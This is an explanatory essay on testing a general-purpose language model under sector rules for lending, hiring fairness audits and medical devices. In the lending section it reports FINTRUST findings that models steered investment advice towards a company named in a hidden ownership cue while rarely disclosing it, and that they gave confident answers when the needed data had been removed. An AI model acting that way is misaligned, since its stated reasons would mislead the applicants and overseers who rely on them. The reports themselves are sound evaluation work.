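# Testing one general-purpose AI model under different sector rules on safety

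## One model in several products

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The company that trains the model usually sells access to customers, who use it to build software for banks, clinics, employers or factories. Regulators in each of those fields have their own rules on safety, fairness and explanation, many of which predate language models. The same model can therefore be subject to several sets of tests, written by different people to address different dangers.

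Suppose one company trains a model and sells it to four customers. A lender uses it to sort loan applications into likely approvals, likely refusals and cases that need a closer look. A medical software firm builds it into an app that suggests insulin doses to people with diabetes. A software vendor uses it to score CVs and sells the scoring tool to employers. A builder of industrial machines uses it to turn an operator's typed instructions into machine settings. All four products start from the same model, but the harms they could cause have little in common. The lender could refuse a sound borrower, the app could suggest an overdose of insulin, the scoring tool could keep a qualified applicant from getting an interview, and a press could fail to stop when a worker's hand is in it.

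### From developer to deployer

The company that trains the model is the *developer*. The medical firm, the CV vendor and the machine builder are *product makers*, because each builds the model into a product for a particular use. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product on people, such as an employer that uses the CV tool on its applicants. The lender built its tool for its own use, so it is both a product maker and a deployer.

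Legal texts divide the chain a little differently. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the maker of a product, and calls a company that integrates a model into its own system a "downstream provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Someone who uses the insulin app at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts companies that build a model into an application as deployers, whereas the Act would generally treat them as providers.

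Which rules apply to a product depends heavily on its *intended use*, the purpose its maker states for it. Under the AI Act, that purpose is drawn from the instructions, the technical documents and sales material such as brochures. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployer who changes a product's purpose can legally become a provider. An employer that bought a note-taking assistant and then started ranking applicants with it might become a provider in this way.

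Older AI tools had fewer steps between developer and user. A company that built a credit-scoring model knew its purpose and often worked alongside the bank. Wang and colleagues explain that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its final uses, which is part of their case for regulating uses instead of models.

### Why the finished product can behave differently

The model reaches the loan applicant or the factory worker along with everything that the product maker and deployer have put around it. Some product makers also fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, so it is no longer quite the model the developer tested.

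The simplest addition is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The CV vendor might instruct the model to ignore career gaps. According to *Position is Power* (2025), OpenAI's published specifications give precedence to the developer's instructions, then to those of the company running the application, then to the user's. Each set of instructions can reflect a different idea of fairness, and the user usually cannot see the first two.

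Filters are separate pieces of software that block certain inputs or outputs. The machine builder could add a hard limit that stops the press from exceeding a fixed speed, whatever setting the model outputs. A poor model with that limit may be safer than a good model without it.

Product makers also connect models to documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently once they had documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 9.2% with retrieval, and about four in five of its unsafe answers with retrieval came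 when the documents were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

Those models are now old, and a follow-up found more mixed results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents five small open models received. Unsafe answers were most common when a document contained the harmful answer. When documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, three of the models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Random documents made every model safer. The idea that harmless text alone makes a model less safe therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025. The documents still changed how the models ranked. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest without documents but the least safe with either kind of relevant document. Both experiments measured answers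 to harmful questions, which is a very different task from calculating an insulin dose, but they show that a developer's safety score for a model alone can fail to predict the safety of a product built on it.

Raman and colleagues note that human decision-makers bring different levels of scepticism and discretion to a system's output. A loan officer who rereads every likely refusal is using a different product from one who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day, even if the software is identical.

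Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring What Matters*, based on their own organisation's applications, that safety testing has to cover the whole application. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which draws on a testing pilot in Singapore, adds that tolerance for error depends on the use and is lower in a clinic than in customer service.

### How a broad word becomes a test

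*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Jobin and colleagues reviewed eighty-four AI ethics documents in 2019 and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but showed no similar agreement on how to put any of them into practice.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure from the social sciences for closing that gap. The evaluator starts with a loose concept, defines it explicitly, builds an instrument to measure what the definition describes, and only then takes measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator has to choose the groups, list the patterns that count (such as comparing people to animals), decide who will do the counting, and specify which outputs to sample. An instrument that works in one setting may fail in another, so the evaluator needs to check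 its validity again in each new setting.

The definition also has to match the claim that someone will use the result to support. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, imagine a tool that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. The tool doesn't measure laziness, so an employer shouldn't read a low score as a sign of it.

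A test is usable for a regulator only if it specifies the quantity to measure, the population to measure it on, the threshold, the time of testing and who must run the test. If any of these is missing, two companies can both report a pass after doing quite different things.

**Robustness.** The AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness in high-risk systems and gives no number. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains what the word needs before anyone can audit it: a set of tests, a description of the faults to test for, and criteria for acceptance. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for the pass mark:

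threshold = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the insulin app's maker claims the app correctly handles 97% of messy entries, such as misspelled foods or glucose readings in the wrong unit, and accepts a drop of two points. The maker's own minimum is then 95%. If the floor for the field is 96%, the higher figure applies, and a measured 95.5% fails. The maker runs the test on entries typical of its patients, before release and after every model update. The formula is useful because it makes the maker write its number down, but it doesn't establish whether 96% is good enough for insulin. The proposal would take the floor from a published benchmark until official standards exist, and a general benchmark seems a weak basis for a medical dose.

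**Transparency.** Article 13 of the AI Act, discussed in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for the people operating them to interpret the output and use it properly. The lender could test this before launch by giving fifty loan officers a batch of sorted applications and asking what each category means and when to overrule it. It might require 90% correct answers, though no regulator has set that figure. Even if the officers passed, a refused applicant would still need a reason in plain words. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) separates these two duties into internal transparency, which lets a firm's own managers understand and audit the model, and external transparency towards customers.

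New York City has a fairness rule for automated hiring tools. Employers may not use one unless it has had a bias audit within one year of use and information about the audit is public (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP, 2023). The audit measures the share of each group that the tool selects. CIO Dive lists the groups as sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. A separate text, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), sets the familiar four-fifths threshold. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024) give the example of a tool that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, which is below the 80% threshold.

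That threshold may not last. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, are unconstitutional. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The National Law Review reported in mid-2026 that the commission planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines. The change was projected to become final in November and take effect in January 2027.

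### The fairness measures

Selection rates are one of several ways to measure fairness. In a hypothetical example, 100 women apply through the CV tool, and recruiters who read every CV by hand judge 40 of them qualified. The tool passes 30 of those 40 (true positives, TP) and rejects 10 (false negatives, FN). It passes 12 of the 60 unqualified women (false positives, FP) and rejects 48 (true negatives, TN). In the same example, the tool passes 50% of men, the group with the highest selection rate.

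| Measure | In words | Formula | Women in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group that receives the favourable decision | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 42 ÷ 100 = 42% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group | group's rate ÷ highest rate | 42 ÷ 50 = 84% |
| False positive rate | Share of the unqualified whom the tool passes | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
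| False negative rate | Share of the qualified whom the tool rejects | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| Predictive value | Share of those passed who are qualified | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 30 ÷ 42 = 71% |
| Counterfactual test | The output stays the same when only a protected trait changes | f(x, a) = f(x, a′) | Same CV, same score, with a man's name |

In the last formula, *f* is the tool, *x* is everything else in the CV, and *a* and *a′* are two values of the protected trait. *Equal error rates* means that the false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. In general, a product cannot satisfy all of these measures for every group at once.

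In the CV tool, a "positive" is a result that favours the applicant. In a lender's model that predicts default, a positive is a predicted default, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the model marks as a bad risk. The two products' false positive rates therefore measure opposite mistakes.

The measures also need different data. An auditor can compute selection rates from decisions and group membership alone. Error rates and predictive value require knowing who was qualified, but Mukundan and colleagues observe that employers mostly see the performance of people they hired. Lenders similarly lack repayment data for the people they refused. The counterfactual test needs no outcome data, so a vendor can run it before selling the product. However, swapping the name on a CV leaves other clues in place, such as a women's college. Language models can also score the same CV differently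 from one run to the next, so a fair comparison requires repeated runs.

### What "safety" covers, and which rules bind

AI regulators are concerned with more than physical injury, so "safety" in what follows also includes unfair treatment and unexplained decisions. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, sets out to protect health, safety and fundamental rights together. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights alongside deaths and serious damage to property. Unexplained decisions matter because, as Crisanto and colleagues explain, it is hard to assess a model's reliability or enforce fairness without transparency. Raman and colleagues argue, however, that the AI Act's criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety over bias.

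The rules differ in reach and in force. New York's hiring rule and the AI Act are both binding law, but the first covers one activity in one city and the second covers many sectors. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also covers many sectors but, as Mukundan and colleagues note, is voluntary guidance. The testing starter kit for generative AI described by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, is also voluntary guidance. A discussion paper has even less force, because a regulator publishes one to ask what a rule should be. Technical standards are usually voluntary, though a law can encourage companies to follow them by treating compliance with a standard as evidence of compliance with the law.

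A sector with few new AI rules can still be regulated by existing ones. Crisanto and colleagues found that most financial authorities had issued no separate regulations on AI, probably because existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already covered the same themes. The lender in the example must comply with many laws, most of which do not mention language models.

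## Lending rules on refusal reasons, model checks and discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the US law that bears most directly on the loan-sorting tool. Congress passed it in 1974 and soon expanded it. It forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, and it entitles refused applicants to the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Banks also answer to examiners, who look at whether their models work. In 2026 the CFPB removed a large part of the discrimination rules, and the banking agencies replaced their guidance on models, but lenders must still give reasons for refusals.

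### Reasons for a refusal

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons and to state them specifically. Saying that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards is not enough. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

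With a traditional scorecard, finding the reasons is arithmetic. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The biggest shortfalls are the principal reasons. With invented figures:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 95 | 55 |
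| Debt relative to income | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Income | 90 | 85 | none |

If a lender used a scorecard to refuse an application, the refusal notice would cite reasons such as missed payments and debt, and anyone with the scorecard could recalculate the score and get the same result. A language model has no such table. Given the application, it outputs the words "likely refusal". If someone asks why, it generates an explanation as a second output, which may have little to do with what produced the first.

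In two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for a refusal, and that they can't tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that either circular is still in force before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, which only set out how the agency reads the law. The April 2026 amendments did not target refusal notices. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, which are loan schemes for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

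In the example, the model's output goes to a loan officer rather than directly to the applicant, which affects where the reasons for a refusal must come from. Under the commentary, where a person makes the judgement, the reasons must relate to the factors in the file that the person actually reviewed. An officer who rereads the application and refuses it can report her own grounds, but if she only clicks "confirm", she has none to report and the lender must again get the reasons from the model.

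### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what drove the output. In *FINTRUST*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on investment advice that is similar to the lender's problem. They paired companies whose share price had risen with companies whose price had fallen, gave eleven language models the price data and some tweets, and recorded which company each model preferred. They also added ownership information to the system prompt, tied sometimes to the better company and sometimes to the worse one. A sound adviser would pick the better company in both cases.

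Most of the models shifted towards the worse company when the prompt tied them to it, often without mentioning the ownership in their reasoning. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, found that the ownership was disclosed in 6.1% of responses from GPT-4.1, 7.2% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.3% from DeepSeek-R1. The lowest and highest rates both came from models fine-tuned for finance, Fin-R1 at 0.5% and DianJin-R1 at 14.1%. When the prompt explicitly required transparency, the models chose the better company even less often.

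The 94% figure for GPT-4.1 probably overstates how many of its explanations were false, because the ownership cue presumably changed nothing in many answers, and leaving out a fact that had no effect is not unfaithful. The researchers also suspect that the models treated the ownership as confidential and hid it, which is a different fault from misreporting their reasoning, though the customer can't tell the two apart. The models date from 2025, and picking shares is not the same as judging loans. Still, the set-up is uncomfortably similar to a real lending product. If a lender's system prompt told the model to be cautious about seasonal workers, seasonal work could be the main cause of a refusal while the model's explanation mentioned only low income.

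A lender can check whether the model's stated reason for a refusal is the real one by changing the facts of the application. Suppose the tool marks an application as a likely refusal in 48 of 50 runs and gives debt relative to income as the main reason. The lender can reduce the debt to a level typical of approved applicants, change nothing else, and run the application 50 more times. If refusals drop to 6, the debt mattered. If they only drop to 45, either something else drove the result or there were two reasons, each sufficient by itself. To distinguish these cases, the lender has to change factors both singly and together, including factors the model never mentioned. Testing five factors on 200 refused applications at 50 runs each takes 50,000 runs, which is a lot of computing for a small lender but not unreasonable. The test only shows how reliable the explanations are in general, so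 an individual applicant's notice could still give the wrong reason.

A design is easier to defend if it keeps the language model out of the lending decision. The model extracts figures from payslips and bank statements, and an ordinary scorecard does the scoring, so the reasons for a refusal come from the scorecard. The model can still misread a payslip, but an officer can check the figure against the document. However, this design loses whatever the model could have added by weighing unusual circumstances that no scorecard covers.

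### What bank model validation involves

Banks used statistical models long before language models, and for fifteen years the standard US reference on checking them was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Validation means finding out whether the model performs as expected and where its limits are.

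As part of that work, reviewers judge a model's *conceptual soundness* by examining its design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the builders' tests. For a loan model, they would ask why the inputs should predict repayment and whether the people in the training data resemble current applicants. The agencies accept that checking the theory isn't practical for every model, and that reviewers may learn more from interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

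*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what later happened. Suppose the model predicted that 4% of the borrowers it approved in January would default within a year, and 7% did. If that gap exceeds the bank's tolerance, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. The analysis covers only borrowers the bank approved, so it misses applicants who would have repaid but whom the model marked for refusal.

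As part of monitoring, banks repeat the checks over time, because a model that once worked can fail when the products, customers or economy change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, sound practice is to tell those affected about the model's limitations and restrict or closely watch its use.

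The same principles apply when the bank buys a model from a vendor. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but they still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. This is hard with a general-purpose model, because its developer trained it on a vast body of text for no particular purpose, may disclose little about that text, and can update the model while the bank is using it.

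SR 26-2 has little force. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, set no pass marks, and state that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act if poor handling of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing text, because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The twelve pages of advice therefore cover a bank that sorts loans with a regression model, but a bank that uses a language model has only the footnote's advice that its own risk management practices should guide its choice of controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) likewise complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. OCC's *Model Risk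 Management* (2026) records that the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

Regulation B has its own validation rule, which affects how a lender may use an applicant's age. The rule distinguishes "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems from "judgmental systems", which include every other method. To qualify as statistically sound, a system must rest on data comparing good and bad credit risks, its builders must have developed it to evaluate creditworthiness, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. A general-purpose model that has only been prompted to sort applications is probably a judgmental system, since nobody developed it to assess credit. A version fine-tuned and validated on the bank's own repayment records would be more likely to qualify.

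### What examiners now look for

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, in "the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC acted first on its own, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November as a framework for the examiners who visit the banks it supervises. The title is the administration's new name for AI in general and does not refer to machines that outthink people. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses covered and says the framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 left out. The framework's main idea is that controls should be stricter where failure would have worse consequences, whatever the technology.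 A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. By that logic, a loan sorter should rank fairly high in risk, since a wrong refusal can mean that someone loses a house.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) is a law firm's summary of the framework. A bank may document the system's intended and excluded uses, and may assess each use before launch and after material changes. It may borrow from model risk management, while allowing for systems that give different answers to the same question or that an outside company keeps updating. It may monitor for rare, serious failures as well as average performance. AI does not alter the bank's legal duties, though its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The summary uses "may" or "could" with nearly every verb, and the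 firm notes that the framework creates no expectations for banks. The framework gives examiners good questions to ask but sets no figure that a loan tool must reach.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, state attorneys general were pressing Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had kept agentic AI out of their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker (2026) takes a calmer view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

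Harker's view seems right for most of the validation work. A bank can apply the principles of SR 26-2 to a language model, and outcomes analysis works the same way whatever produced the prediction. But language models also fail in ways that scorecards don't. When Hu and colleagues deleted the numbers needed to answer a financial question, the models should have declined to answer, but between 16% of responses (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 38% (Llama 4) gave an answer and described it as certain. In a separate test, eight of the models scored between 5.6 and 5.9 out of 6 on misspelled questions and badly scanned documents, but between 3.1 and 4.5 when the answer wasn't in the document.

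A bank that tests its loan tool only on messy paperwork could miss failures that occur when paperwork is missing, so it should test both. It could take 300 complete applications, remove the payslip from each, and count how often the tool flags the application for closer review instead of making up an income. Current models probably do better than those of 2025, but the test takes little effort, so the bank should run it rather than assume the result.

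### The end of the federal effects test

Until July 2026, a lender could break ECOA without meaning to discriminate, because Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful means could reasonably meet that need as well.

The old rule could have applied to the loan tool as follows, again with invented figures. The tool gives weight to how long applicants have lived at their current address. It approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and 4.0% of the approved borrowers default. The lender shows that address history helps predict repayment, which is a business need. An analyst then rebuilds the tool without that factor. Defaults rise to 4.1%, and approvals of Black applicants rise to 52%. Under the old rule, the lender would have had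 trouble defending the first version, because an alternative that performed almost as well did much less harm. Regulation B never set a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so how close the alternative's performance had to be was always open to argument.

The CFPB (2026) published its amendment on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. The bureau deleted the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change carries out an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to abandon disparate impact across the government, including in employment.

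The CFPB's case rests mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) adds the argument that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law.

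Critics cite the history of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) points to fifty years of agreement among Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under the three previous administrations. The old text of Regulation B, which dated from 1977, cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The number of objections can't settle the legal dispute, which depends on whether a court gives more weight to the words missing from the Act or to the long practice. The present Supreme Court tends to favour the text. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the question to reach that court and thinks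 the bureau may well win there.

Another objection concerns software more than statutes. In the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center argues that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-enhanced products. This seems to be the critics' best practical point, because intent is hard to find in a model that nobody told to discriminate. A loan tool that has learned to mark down certain postcodes may never have processed a word about race, and comparing approval rates is one of the few ways to notice the discrimination.

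Two lawsuits challenge the rule. On 27 May the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, DC. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) lists their claims: the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute, beyond the bureau's authority, procedurally defective, and invalid because of how the bureau's acting director came to hold the post. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, which surprised Consumer Finance Monitor. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a state association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The amended rule stays in force unless a court sets it aside.

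### Where disparate impact survives

Mortgages come under the Fair Housing Act as well as ECOA. In a 2015 case about housing subsidies in Texas, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. An agency cannot undo that holding by rewriting its regulations.

State law is the other main source of these rules. Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact. Massachusetts has already used its law against an automated lender. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that the company's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, partly by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. She also alleged that some of its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

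A lender that operates nationally, or makes any mortgages, therefore still needs approval rates by group. Mortgage lenders have to collect data on race and sex, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for it on most other loans. For those loans, analysts usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates carry over into the approval rates.

The amended rule also stops for-profit lenders that find a gap from remedying it with a special purpose credit programme that uses race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They can still look for a version of the tool that produces a smaller gap.

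### Changing the applicant's age, sex and race

Disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait, remains unlawful under ECOA, and a benchmark can test for it quite directly. In the credit part of FinTrust, Hu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 loan cases from the German Credit dataset and asked whether each customer was likely to default. They then changed the customer's age, sex or race and checked whether the answer changed. They sorted the cases into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether it stayed the same.

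Fin-R1, a small model fine-tuned for finance, did best on correctness and stability together, and DianJin-R1, another finance model, also did well. Llama 4 was unstable. The researchers report that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, did significantly worse, and they suggest that the extra thinking gives irrelevant personal details more chance to affect the answer. This explanation doesn't fit all of their results, because they also classify Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 as reasoning models. Finance training may correct a harm that reasoning does in general models, but showing this would require comparing the same model with and without that training.

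Some of the instability may also be noise, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.8 where a model allowed it, which makes answers vary from run to run. A lender copying the test should first rerun the unchanged files to measure this variation. If 7% of answers flip on a rerun and 8% flip when the customer's sex is changed, sex explains very little. The test also relies on loans from a West German bank in the 1970s, and the records have been online for so long that the models may have been trained on them, including the correct answers.

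This counterfactual test matches the legal theory of disparate treatment and cannot detect disparate impact. A tool that penalises short address histories would give the same answer whatever race appeared in the file, so it would score as perfectly stable and still produce the gap between 60% and 42% in the example above. A tool that predicted default for everybody would also score as perfectly stable. FinTrust guards against that problem by recording correctness alongside stability, but a lender that quoted only the stability figure would lose this safeguard.

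Even for disparate treatment, the match with US credit law is imperfect, because Hu and colleagues treat any change of answer as a fault, whichever trait they altered. The law has no exception that lets a scoring system hold race or sex against an applicant, but it lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a predictor, provided age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A judgmental system may not use age that way. An answer that changes when the customer's age goes from 25 to 45 might therefore be lawful in a validated scorecard and unlawful in a language model prompted to do the same job. If a developer reports one combined stability score for age, sex and race, the lender can't tell which trait caused the failures.

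### The EU and UK

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can demand human intervention if a lender has assessed their creditworthiness by automated processing. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. The American notice must identify the principal reasons, but ECOA gives the applicant no right to have a person review the decision. The EU's AI Act also classifies credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, which brings further duties.

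The UK differs more on model checks. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has applied its own model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, and the principles don't exempt generative AI. If one of those banks used the loan-sorting tool, it would struggle to argue that "needs a closer look" isn't a model output because it isn't a number.

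## Medical device review of products built on language models

The insulin app in the running example closely resembles one on the market. The California company UpDoc makes an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin. Patients can speak or type to it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices in the US, cleared the app on 23 December 2025. UpDoc announced the clearance six months later and, according to McGuireWoods, described the app as the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

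The FDA's clearance documents for UpDoc do not mention a language model. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. That statement could be consistent with UpDoc's clearance if officials think of UpDoc as a dose calculator with a chat window, which is roughly how the documents present it.

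### A fixed calculation behind the conversation

According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's cloud software includes a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". The Conversation Service collects glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and gives the patient instructions. The dose comes from a plan that the patient's clinician has entered, which specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. No single adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise.

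The split stops the model from choosing a dose, but the model can still affect the dose by recording a reading incorrectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient takes 20 units a night and the plan adds 2 units if the average of three morning readings is above 130. The readings are 118, 122 and 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the model records 118 as 180, the average becomes 141, and the calculator correctly follows the plan and adds 2 units the patient doesn't need. The 20% limit allows an increase of up to 4 units, so it doesn't catch the mistake. A maker can reduce this risk by having the app read each number back, or by taking readings straight from a connected glucose meter, which UpDoc also allows.

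UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that most AI-enabled devices have reached the market this way. UpDoc compared its app to d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings, and the FDA judged that the two had the same intended use. In the clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the app is listed under a regulation for predictive pulmonary-function value calculators because the agency classifies drug dose calculators there.

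UpDoc's own summary, attached to the letter, lists the main differences from d-Nav as voice and chat entry, symptom logging, and a lock. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, without trying to interpret the symptom.

### What the FDA saw, and what UpDoc may change

The FDA's summary lists both "non-clinical performance" and "clinical studies" as "Not applicable", and UpDoc's summary confirms that the company did no clinical testing. The agency relied instead on usability studies and software documentation. In the usability studies, patients and clinicians performed the critical tasks without errors that could compromise safety. The software documentation included a risk analysis, cybersecurity material and tests across expected uses, at the level of detail the FDA wants when a software fault could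 seriously hurt someone.

Neither document gives an error rate for the conversation, overall or by accent. The full submission, which is confidential, may contain such figures. Still, a developer couldn't cite this clearance as evidence that its model is safe in medicine, because the public record doesn't identify the model or report how well it performed. The clearance also doesn't suggest that the FDA would accept a model that chose the dose.

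The case shows how a product maker can pass a sector's test by limiting what the model may decide. UpDoc could point to an older product that did the same calculation, and anyone with the clinician's plan and the readings can work out why the app gave a particular dose. A machine builder who keeps the emergency stop outside the model gets the same benefit. The drawback, as with the lender's scorecard, is that the design can't use anything else the model might have detected. If a patient mentions starting steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar, a good doctor would rethink the plan, but a fixed rule accounts for the tablets only if somebody wrote them into it.

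The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes a company may make later without a new application. The agency's summary gives the number of categories as six but lists five: new default settings, new insulin products, extra dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, interface improvements, and new data entry methods. After any change, dosing must stay deterministic, the software must pass every automated test, and readings imported from another source must match manual entries exactly.

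The plan lists Spanish and Mandarin as interface improvements, alongside colours and icons. Translation is a fairly minor change for an app with buttons, but in an app that processes spoken descriptions of blood sugar, a new language creates new ways for speech to be misrecognised. The published plan has no separate accuracy target for each language. None of the five categories mentions replacing or updating the language model.

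### The discussion paper of August 2026

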